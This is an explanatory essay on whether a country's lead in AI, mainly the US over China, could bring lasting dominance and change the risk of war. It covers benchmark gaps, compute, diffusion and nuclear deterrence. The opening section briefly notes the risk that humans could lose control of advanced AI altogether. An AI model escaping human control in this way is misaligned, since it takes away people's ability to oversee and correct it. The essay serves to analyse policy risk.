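# How a country's lead in AI could shape the long-run future and the risk of war between great powers

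## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Countries, above all the United States and China, now compete in artificial intelligence (AI). Many officials, company heads and scholars believe that the country ahead in advanced AI could gain far more than the usual rewards of leading an industry. In this debate, a lead is how far one country is ahead of another on a stated measure of AI: how capable its models are, how much computing power it has, how widely its economy uses the technology, or what its armed forces do with it.

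The claim is that a lead in AI could give one country lasting influence over humanity's future, including who rules and by which values, and that the prospect of such a lead could make war between rivals more or less likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list reasons for both hope and fear. Very rapid growth might ease conflicts over scarce goods, and AI could help states monitor arms-control agreements or keep leaders from misreading one another. But AI could also shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, leave each side unsure who is stronger, and increase the fear of being overtaken. They conclude that racing is profoundly dangerous, partly because humans could lose control of the AI altogether, a risk that earlier arms races did not carry.

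### Five premises

Getting from a lead in AI to these outcomes takes five premises:

1. Leads can be large, or can become large.
2. A lead converts into military or economic dominance.
3. The dominant country can make its dominance last.
4. It matters which country that is.
5. Rivals foresee all this and act on it.

Lasting dominance requires large leads, conversion and durability together. If, for illustration, someone gives each a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, they should put lasting dominance at about 34 percent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A person can therefore find every step plausible and still think the conclusion improbable. Influence short of dominance requires less. The US government says on its *AI Action Plan* website that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, and a country could set standards without being able to defeat anyone.

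The part of the claim about war depends on what governments believe. A government that wrongly expects its rival to become unbeatable may behave much as it would if it were right. Rendall and colleagues make this point about nuclear forces, arguing that even an unjustified worry about a first strike could make states quick to launch in a crisis. Evidence that leads are small or short-lived therefore directly weakens the case for lasting influence, but it eases fears of war only if governments know about it and believe it.

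The forecast that AI will make one country dominant for centuries is a reason to take sides only if it matters which country that is. Someone who thought every candidate equally likely to abuse the position could accept the forecast and still have no preference.

### Frontier models, compute and the intelligence explosion

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run such models. So far, more compute has steadily produced better models. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and International Security* that the largest current models took more than ten billion times as much compute to build as the largest models of 2010. Since autumn 2024, developers have also used compute to let models reason for longer before answering, which brought an immediate jump in performance on many difficult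 problems.

The same paper contains a rough estimate that the United States has more than five million GPUs, the chips that do most of this work, dedicated to AI. These chips could produce several times as much text in a day as there is in all the books ever written. Pruet and colleagues concede that output on this scale does not yet change the foundations of a nation's power, either because the models are too weak or because nobody has found the right methods. The concession carries some weight because all four wrote for OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in people believing that compute makes nations strong.

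Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasts of their arrival vary widely. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many researchers now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here.

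An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. Researchers build a model good enough to do part of their work, the model helps them build a better one, and the better model does a larger share of the work on its successor. This loop can run through software alone or extend to chip design and the factories that make chips. Developers can copy a model as often as their compute allows, so once they have one capable AI researcher, they could soon have a very large number.

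A hypothetical example shows why this would matter for a lead. Suppose a country needs twelve months to build its next generation of AI, and each generation halves the time needed for the one after it, so the next three take six months, three months and six weeks. A rival progresses at the same pace but starts six months later. After 23 months, the leader has finished four generations, at months 12, 18, 21 and 22.5, while the rival has finished one, at month 18. The rival's six-month delay has put it three generations behind. If every generation took twelve months, the same delay would never put it more than one generation behind.

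It is uncertain whether real progress could accelerate like this. More than half of the respondents in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that technological development would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks. Sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, answer that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement, production and everyday practice, which all take time. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of the loop are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf, now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They cite PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark on which AI agents attempt the later stages of training another model. However, agents that speed up engineers' work are still some way from a loop that can run without engineers, and the gap in the example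 would keep widening only if the loop kept accelerating.

### Anarchy, the balance of power and the security dilemma

Scholars of international relations describe the world of states as anarchic, meaning that no authority above states can enforce promises or protect the weak. A company that suspects a competitor of breaking safety rules can complain to a regulator, but a government that suspects another government of doing so has to rely on its own strength, its allies and whatever inspections the other side will accept. This is why Rendall and colleagues expect a "race to the bottom" on AI safety to be harder to stop between countries than within one. They also note that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy with a hierarchy, with itself at the top.

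The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. Because no authority stands above them, governments watch this balance closely, and when one state grows threateningly strong, others often arm or form alliances against it. Since the ancient Greek historian Thucydides, analysts have seen uneven growth as a cause of war because it shifts power between states. AI makes the balance harder to judge. An intelligence service can count planes and missiles, but it has no similarly direct way to measure AI capability, and developers' own tests are imprecise and often misleading. Two governments may therefore look at similar evidence and each conclude that it would win a war.

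In a security dilemma, one side's defence looks like a threat to the other. Suppose the United States builds data centres to improve its defences against cyberattack. Chinese officials cannot tell whether the same machines will also find weaknesses in Chinese networks or design new weapons, so they expand their own programme. American officials take that expansion as proof of hostile intent and build more. Both countries end up less secure, even if neither meant to attack. General-purpose AI is prone to causing this dilemma because a hospital, a research laboratory and an army can all use the same model, and an outsider cannot easily see which of them is using it.

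The evidence on whether China is already racing is mixed. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that actors associated with the United States built nearly all of that narrative. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet* that China "very much sees it as a race" and regards AI as a way to maximise power. The two judgements are compatible, since a government can want to lead the world in AI without staking everything on superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may come to feel compelled to race if the American narrative takes hold, which would be an example of the security dilemma.

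### A short history of the claim

The best-known early version of the claim is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that whoever first built superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, his term for an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. In his account, any group with a successful project could gain this advantage, not only a country.

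Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recast the argument as a contest between the United States and China. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the US-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He thought a lead of mere months could be decisive if an intelligence explosion went quickly. He feared that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, an example of what writers on the subject call lock-in. He also argued that a larger lead would allow more work on safety, because a country two years ahead could use some of that time to make its systems safe, while a country two months ahead would have no margin.

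Rendall and colleagues doubt several links in this reasoning. An American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator in the United States too. The plan also depends on China letting the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and on the American government giving up part of its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner himself expected China to be able to steal the key algorithms, or finished models, from poorly guarded American laboratories, in which case a lead could vanish before anyone could use it.

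In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a national priority rating for the supplies they need. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. Their definition of AGI included systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) reports one commissioner's argument that, historically, the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That supports the idea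 that early leads matter, but it leaves open how long such a shift lasts and whether AGI would have the same effect.

The US government adopted the language of winning in 2025. The *AI Action Plan* website describes the United States as in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. President Donald Trump's statement in the plan, quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'*, called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Later that year he launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order, published in the Federal Register, that likened the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the order is about using AI to speed up science, which falls short of the AGI programme the Commission had wanted.

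In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up. Trump replied that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to the Associated Press report *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Later that month he told the United Nations that he preferred the word "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence", as Republic World reported in *Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence*. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in November he called the United States the world leader in superintelligence. He uses the word for technology that already exists, so his statements are not evidence that anyone has built superintelligence in the technical sense. President Xi Jinping has instead spoken of cooperation. He said in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country",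 according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

American policy has been less consistent than the speeches suggest. Rendall and colleagues point out that the government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that a few months' lead would determine the world's future would have little reason to let its rival buy chips that could help it catch up.

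### The sceptical starting point

Sceptics point out that powerful technologies usually spread. Rivals buy them, copy them, read the published research or steal the designs, and the inventor's advantage shrinks. They expect AI to spread in the same way and leave no country dominant. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke et al., 2023), a RAND study based on discussions with technologists, policymakers and scholars, predicted that the ability to build powerful AI applications would become ever more diffuse. The experts consulted also agreed that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance. The forecast of diffusion has held up fairly well. By September 2026 the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by only a few months on benchmarks, as MyJoyOnline reported, and many were free to download. This makes American superiority at invention look less valuable than the experts supposed,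 though they could still be right about China, since matching an advance is easier than making one.

Some sceptics reject the picture of a race altogether. *National Power After AI*, a paper from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which unfolded in waves over decades and changed what national power consisted of. Railways, for instance, raised the value of the raw materials for steel. A country that got AI first could still lose ground to one whose population, institutions and resources better suited the new conditions. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argues similarly in MyJoyOnline that the United States may now have the most advanced AI while China gains great influence by making capable AI cheap and ubiquitous.

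Much of the disagreement is over how AI capability grows as developers add resources. Pruet and colleagues distinguish gradual improvement, which they associate with the view of AI as a "normal technology", from improvement in abrupt jumps. If AI improves gradually, countries that are behind have time to adapt and little reason to attack. If it improves in abrupt jumps, a slight lead at the right moment could be decisive, and the country behind would have more reason to strike before then. They also describe a mixed case, in which AI becomes extraordinary in a few areas, such as cybersecurity, and stays ordinary elsewhere.

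History only partly supports the sceptics. The marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors determine their longitude, exposed nations that had been safe from European navies. Steamships and quinine later extended Europe's military reach further. These technologies spread among the European powers long before the people Europeans conquered could use them. Europeans came to rule much of the world, though no single European country ruled all of it. The spread of AI between the United States and China could likewise prevent either from dominating the other while doing little to help countries that lag behind both.

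## What counts as a lead in AI, and how large it is now

Different countries can hold the four kinds of lead in AI: models, compute and chip-making, economic use, and military use. The United States has better models and far more compute, but China leads in robots and research publications, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index.

### The best model

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. No American company keeps the lead for long. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023,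 but Epoch AI finds that no later model has stayed on top for much more than three months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a similar gap in spring 2026. It assumed that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. It then estimated each model's ability by fitting this formula to results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model that CAISI had tested by then, scored 800, about level with an American model from eight months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

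The next Chinese model that CAISI examined, GLM-5.2, came somewhat closer to American models. The Beijing company Z.ai released it in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it matched an American model from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months, and one from February 2026 in cyber tasks, a lag of four months.

Other measurements show almost no gap in performance. According to Business Today (2026), the Stanford researchers said the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. They also counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the 2024 counts as 40 and 15. By October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year, according to *US lead in AI over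 China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026).

Analysts even disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, because Chinese companies face export controls, depend on domestic chips that are still maturing, and are losing the ability to learn from American models.

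### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected for its own technical report, and about eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its list before it saw any results, and two of its nine main benchmarks were not public, which makes it harder for developers to train on the questions. In PortBench, one of the two private benchmarks, models rewrite software tools in a different programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Both scored at least 96 percent on mathematics competitions, so those tests now barely distinguish them. All this is a good reason to trust the larger estimate, although outsiders cannot rerun the private tests, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants to be ahead.

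The reception of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is another example. In tests by the evaluator Arena, K3 beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, the work of building what users see on a website. Axios reported the result under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to use a flaw to run any code it liked, while the best American models did so for 20 of them on average. These results were preliminary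 and covered only cyber skills, so they do not refute Arena's, but they suggest that K3 was well behind in one skill while at the frontier in another.

Gaps in percent are also misleading when scores approach the maximum. Bloomberg Intelligence took its 3 percent from LiveBench, a benchmark on which DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of 100 and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, so DeepSeek's shortfall was about 14 percent larger. The date of a test matters for the same reason, since a real gap can disappear from the scores once the test has become easy for every model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to compare all past models on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era.

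Converting a gap into months also requires a choice of method. Developers release models every few weeks or months, so a new Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an older American one. Counting back to the American model just above the Chinese score understates the gap, while counting back to the one just below overstates it. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

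Evaluators can also compare only the models they have access to. According to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026), the company initially gave its Mythos Preview only to selected partners. CAISI had access and included Mythos in its July tests. On the benchmark for exploiting browser flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, the best publicly available American model in the comparison scored 41 percent, and Mythos scored 57 percent. A comparison of public models alone would have missed nearly half of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos. Chinese companies may also be holding back strong models, so nobody outside the laboratories knows the true gap.

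Distillation, in which a company sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, also complicates measuring the lead. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, accuses them of doing this on a large scale. The US government has made similar charges. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a government science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. If the accusations are true, Chinese models' benchmark results depend partly on continued access to American models, and the gap could widen if American companies managed to cut off that access. The Decoder adds that K3's weak cyber results fit the allegation. One possible reason is that safeguards on public American models block many cyber requests, which would leave fewer answers to train on.

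### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models are those anyone can download and run. Many of the best are Chinese, but their lag behind closed models is not a direct measure of China's lag. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber skills. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute had earlier estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

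None of these figures compares China with the United States. If an American company released the weights of its second-best model, the open-weight lag might shrink even though China was no closer to the frontier. The lag might also grow without China falling further behind, if a Chinese company kept its best model closed. Epoch AI's data already include exceptions to the usual pattern from both countries: an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which customers could use only through the company's servers. Anthropic also observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open releases.

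The same confusion appears in news headlines. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports on an analysis by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models. Mozilla's estimate is that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla also assumes that users reach the models through a hosting service. Few could run K3 themselves, because Mozilla's recommended set-up needs at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on the index Mozilla used.

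### Months and capability can come apart

To convert a lead in months into a lead in capability, one needs to know how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a four-month lead equals about 4.7 points (14 × 4/12).

If AI systems take over much of AI research and progress becomes ten times faster, a country whose lead stays the same in months could end up much further ahead in what its AI can do. The frontier would rise by 140 points a year, so the same four-month lead would equal about 47 points, a gap that would take 40 months to open at the old pace. The whole advance from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 was about 28 points.

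The lead could also shrink when measured in time. A rival that stayed 4.7 points behind during the faster period would be only about twelve days behind. The outcome depends on what is holding the rival back. If it needs four months to rebuild each new model, it will stay four months behind and the gap in points will grow. But if it can learn from the leader's models almost at once, it can keep the gap in points constant, so the delay will shrink as progress speeds up.

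Real data are less regular than the example. Open-weight models lag by 8 points, which at 14 points a year would be almost seven months, but Epoch AI measures a lag of four months. The best closed models may have improved faster than their trend in early 2026, or the period may have included a large jump. Index points measure success on tests, and nobody knows how many points it takes to gain a military or economic advantage.

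### Compute, chips and electricity

The American lead is much larger in compute than in models. According to Segal, the United States had about 75 percent of the combined performance of the world's GPU clusters in May 2025, five times China's 15 percent.

The gap may be even wider in the production of new chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which China's Huawei produces 4 percent as much total computing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China's chipmakers lack the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic wants tighter export controls to secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months, so it has a reason to stress Chinese weakness. The comparison also covers only one company from each country and leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese developers buy or rent.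 But Qian, who is sceptical of American anxiety about the race, agrees in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China remains far behind in both advanced chips and memory.

China has kept its models within several months of the frontier with a fifth of the United States' compute. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese talent, distillation and gaps in the export controls. A shortage of compute may also limit a country in ways that benchmark scores don't measure, since two countries with equally good models could differ greatly in how many copies they can run.

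China leads in electricity, generating about twice as much as the United States, though less per person. Chinese industry uses almost two-thirds of that power. Cheap power helps Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that it cannot make up for chips they don't have, so the advantage is largely potential for now. It would matter much more if China learned to make good chips in large numbers.

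Talent is similarly divided. Segal writes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, but that the United States attracts the most talented. Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of them still did.

### Use in the economy and the armed forces

Anthropic separates the use of AI at home from its distribution abroad, and a country can do well at one without the other. Some evidence on distribution comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. In August 2026, seven of its ten most-used models were Chinese, by Mozilla's count. Price is part of their appeal. The Chinese model K3 cost 40 percent less than the Anthropic model it outranked on Arena's general text leaderboard, according to Axios. However, the Linux Foundation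 found that closed models took 96 percent of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Though from different periods, the two figures suggest that a country can supply much of the world's AI use and earn little from it. OpenRouter is also a poor guide to the whole market, since large customers can buy directly from developers.

Figures for domestic AI use are harder to compare. The Chinese government promotes AI across the economy through its AI+ Initiative, and Anthropic warns that China could make up for its weaker models if it integrated nearly-as-good AI more quickly. But the initiative is a plan, and Qian complains that observers of China often mistake stated ambitions for achievements.

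Armed forces publish little about how they use AI, so the evidence on a military lead is mostly examples. American forces used Anthropic's Claude to support operations in Iran, according to Segal. Anthropic reports that China's People's Liberation Army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. Neither example shows whose forces gain more from AI. The cyber tests of K3 come closer to measuring a lead, but they compare models, and a military lead also depends on whether soldiers and officers can use what the laboratories build.

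Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well forces absorb it. This can be hard even for a country with leading AI companies. While American forces were using Anthropic's model Claude, the Pentagon was in a dispute with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Segal contrasts this with China's policy of military-civil fusion, which speeds the flow of commercial technology to the army, and he considers the stable relationship between the Chinese state and companies an advantage.

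### Inventing a technology and spreading it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and gain uses in almost every industry. Ding thinks the largest gains come once ordinary businesses across the economy have learned to use the technology, often after decades. A common alternative view is that a country rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits. In Ding's account, the country that spreads the technology most widely grows faster for long enough to overtake its rivals, even if the inventors lived elsewhere. To do this, it most needs many ordinary engineers and technicians, and the schools that train them.

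Ding has three main historical cases. In the first Industrial Revolution, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and adjust iron machinery. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy because its factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts on a much larger scale. In the late twentieth century, Japan did so well in consumer electronics and memory chips that many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it never did because the United States trained far more people in computing and spread computers more widely through its economy.

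Other examples fit the pattern. Pruet and colleagues note that factories at first used electricity only to replace their central source of mechanical power, and they suggest today's users of AI may be making a similar mistake. CSET points to Germany's Blitzkrieg, which succeeded because of a new way of using motor vehicles and radios.

However, the theory rests on only three cases, and winners and losers differed in more than how well they spread technology. The United States also had a large population and abundant resources, and Japan suffered a financial crash around 1990. The theory also doesn't imply that China will win, as Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than at producing them. If he is right that power depends on spreading technology, an American lead of several months in models matters much less than how well each country's hospitals, factories and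 offices learn to use AI.

The main objection is that AGI may not need a skilled workforce to spread. Past technologies spread slowly partly because people had to learn to install, adapt and repair them. AGI could, by definition, do nearly all the cognitive part of that work. A company might ask the system to study its operations, rewrite its software and train its staff, and would need few engineers of its own. The speed of adoption would then depend more on compute, which would favour the United States.

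There are already signs that people need less training to use AI than they needed for earlier technologies. Roughly one person in ten worldwide was using large AI models in early 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, according to Pruet and colleagues. But chatting with a model is much easier than reorganising a business around one. Even AGI would face licensing rules, slow purchasing departments and managers who do not trust it, and someone would still have to build any factory it designed. The objection is therefore strongest for work done entirely on computers. In manufacturing, the need for machines and robots would still limit how quickly a country could benefit, and China starts from a stronger position there.

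## Whether a lead could yield military dominance

A country with better AI than its rivals can expect better weapons and better intelligence, but dominance requires much more. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*. A country can have this advantage without using it. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to its time, since a weapon that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Dominating the world may also be harder than destroying it, because the dominant country might have to be safe from every present and future attack.

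Ordinary military superiority falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage. The United States has stronger conventional forces than Russia and an economy about 15 times as large, yet it cannot dictate to Russia on matters the Russian government considers vital. Winning one war would not be enough either, since the winner may still face other enemies. Hegemony is leadership that other states mostly accept, either because they benefit from it or because resisting would be worse for them. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would not need even this partial consent. When Amodei writes of "robust military superiority" for the United States, he may mean something weaker than Bostrom does.

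Aschenbrenner goes further in Situational Awareness, where he expects superintelligence to be decisive in itself. He contrasts it with stealth aircraft and hypersonic missiles, saying that a country behind in those can compensate with strengths elsewhere.

For a lead in AI to yield military dominance, the leader's AI would have to speed up weapons research, and the leader would have to build the new weapons in quantity before its rivals responded. The weapons would also have to defeat conventional forces and prevent nuclear retaliation.

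### From better AI to more weapons

Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed recent case for dominance in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s, because much of its cost is intellectual work. At the American rocket companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development account for 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 to 22 percent. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference covers design and testing costs, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales.

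These figures support a large saving, but not a tenfold one by themselves. The remaining 31 to 51 percent of spending goes on making and launching the products, so if AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold saving would also require cutting production and launch costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Some of that money pays for engineers and expensive components, so AI could reduce these costs too, but Pimpale's forecast depends on a large reduction without better robots.

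Turning a design into a weapon that soldiers can use also takes time, even if the design itself was easy to produce. Fearon gives an example in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Suppose an AI works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. Managers still have to set up factories and production lines, and officers have to decide who commands the swarms, how to train with them and which older weapons to give up. They have conflicting interests and don't share everything they know. Fearon therefore suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever country can reorganise its arms industry, an ability that probably depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

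Whether rivals can respond in time depends on how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt, according to Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and discussed their argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If the advantage comes faster, those states are vulnerable for a time. A surprise is most likely when the leader has the least to build. Rivals would notice a leader filling the oceans with sensors or building a vast missile defence, and would have years to react, but they might not notice software that suddenly made much better use of intelligence the leader already collected.

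### Defeating conventional forces

The case that a lead in AI could give a country a large military advantage is fairly good. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian forces. Fearon thinks better AI targeting could similarly help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A country would gain even more if its AI could remove every intruder from its own networks while shutting down the enemy's communications and sensors. He does not know whether this is realistic, or whether the enemy would find out in advance.

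Fearon expects AI to favour the defender once both sides have similar technology, because an attacking army has to cross open ground, where better surveillance and targeting make it easier to hit. Cyberattacks could also discourage both sides from starting a war, because a commander who suspects that the enemy has broken into his systems cannot count on a complicated operation going to plan. Fearon offers both ideas as guesses, and neither effect would protect a country whose rival alone had the technology. Even so, an army that can seize a disputed region may be unable to conquer a great power, because the losing government can threaten to use nuclear weapons.

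### Second-strike capability

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. It depends on having enough weapons that an attacker cannot find or destroy. The United States spreads its weapons across underground silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places.

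Nuclear weapons can devastate a country's cities without first defeating its army. This is why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion, although its population is 7 percent of America's and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its wealth. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more, and governments care about few things more than their own survival.

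To escape this constraint, the leading country could try to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before launch, block the launch order, or shoot down the missiles. Strategists call an attack that destroys the whole arsenal a "splendid first strike". AI might help with all three, and the leading country could combine them.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are hard to find because the ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and the boats are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. AI could combine faint sonar, magnetic and satellite signals that human analysts would miss. Pimpale expects the leader to build large networks of satellites, some using radar to spot the wakes of moving submarines and others using lasers to detect boats up to 200 metres down. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence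 and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI that reliably locates submarines could erode a state's confidence that it could retaliate.

Pimpale acknowledges that the radar works only in certain conditions, the lasers need clear weather, and today's drones don't operate well enough on their own. Winter-Levy and Lalwani add that most underwater drones have little endurance and that an enemy could sabotage sensors in waters it contests. States can jam signals, play recorded submarine noise underwater as a decoy, or keep their submarines close to home. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could even move missile submarines inland, to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

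The Cold War partly supports both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. A technological lead can weaken one part of a rival's nuclear force for years. But this lead never gave the United States the ability to launch a "splendid first strike", one that would have left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

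Mobile launchers look more vulnerable to AI. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, providing pictures to train image-recognition systems. AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb. Defenders can respond with netting over roads, dummy launchers and faster driving. In a crisis, they could also attack the satellites. Many of these measures are cheap and simple, so a country far behind in AI could still use them. It could also use whatever AI it had to make its deceptions more convincing. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks AI may turn out to be a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

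### Missile defence

An attacker that could shoot down the surviving missiles would not need to destroy every launcher. But it would have to intercept hundreds of land-based missiles, which fly at about 20 times the speed of sound and take about 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention American discussions of a missile defense system costing around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

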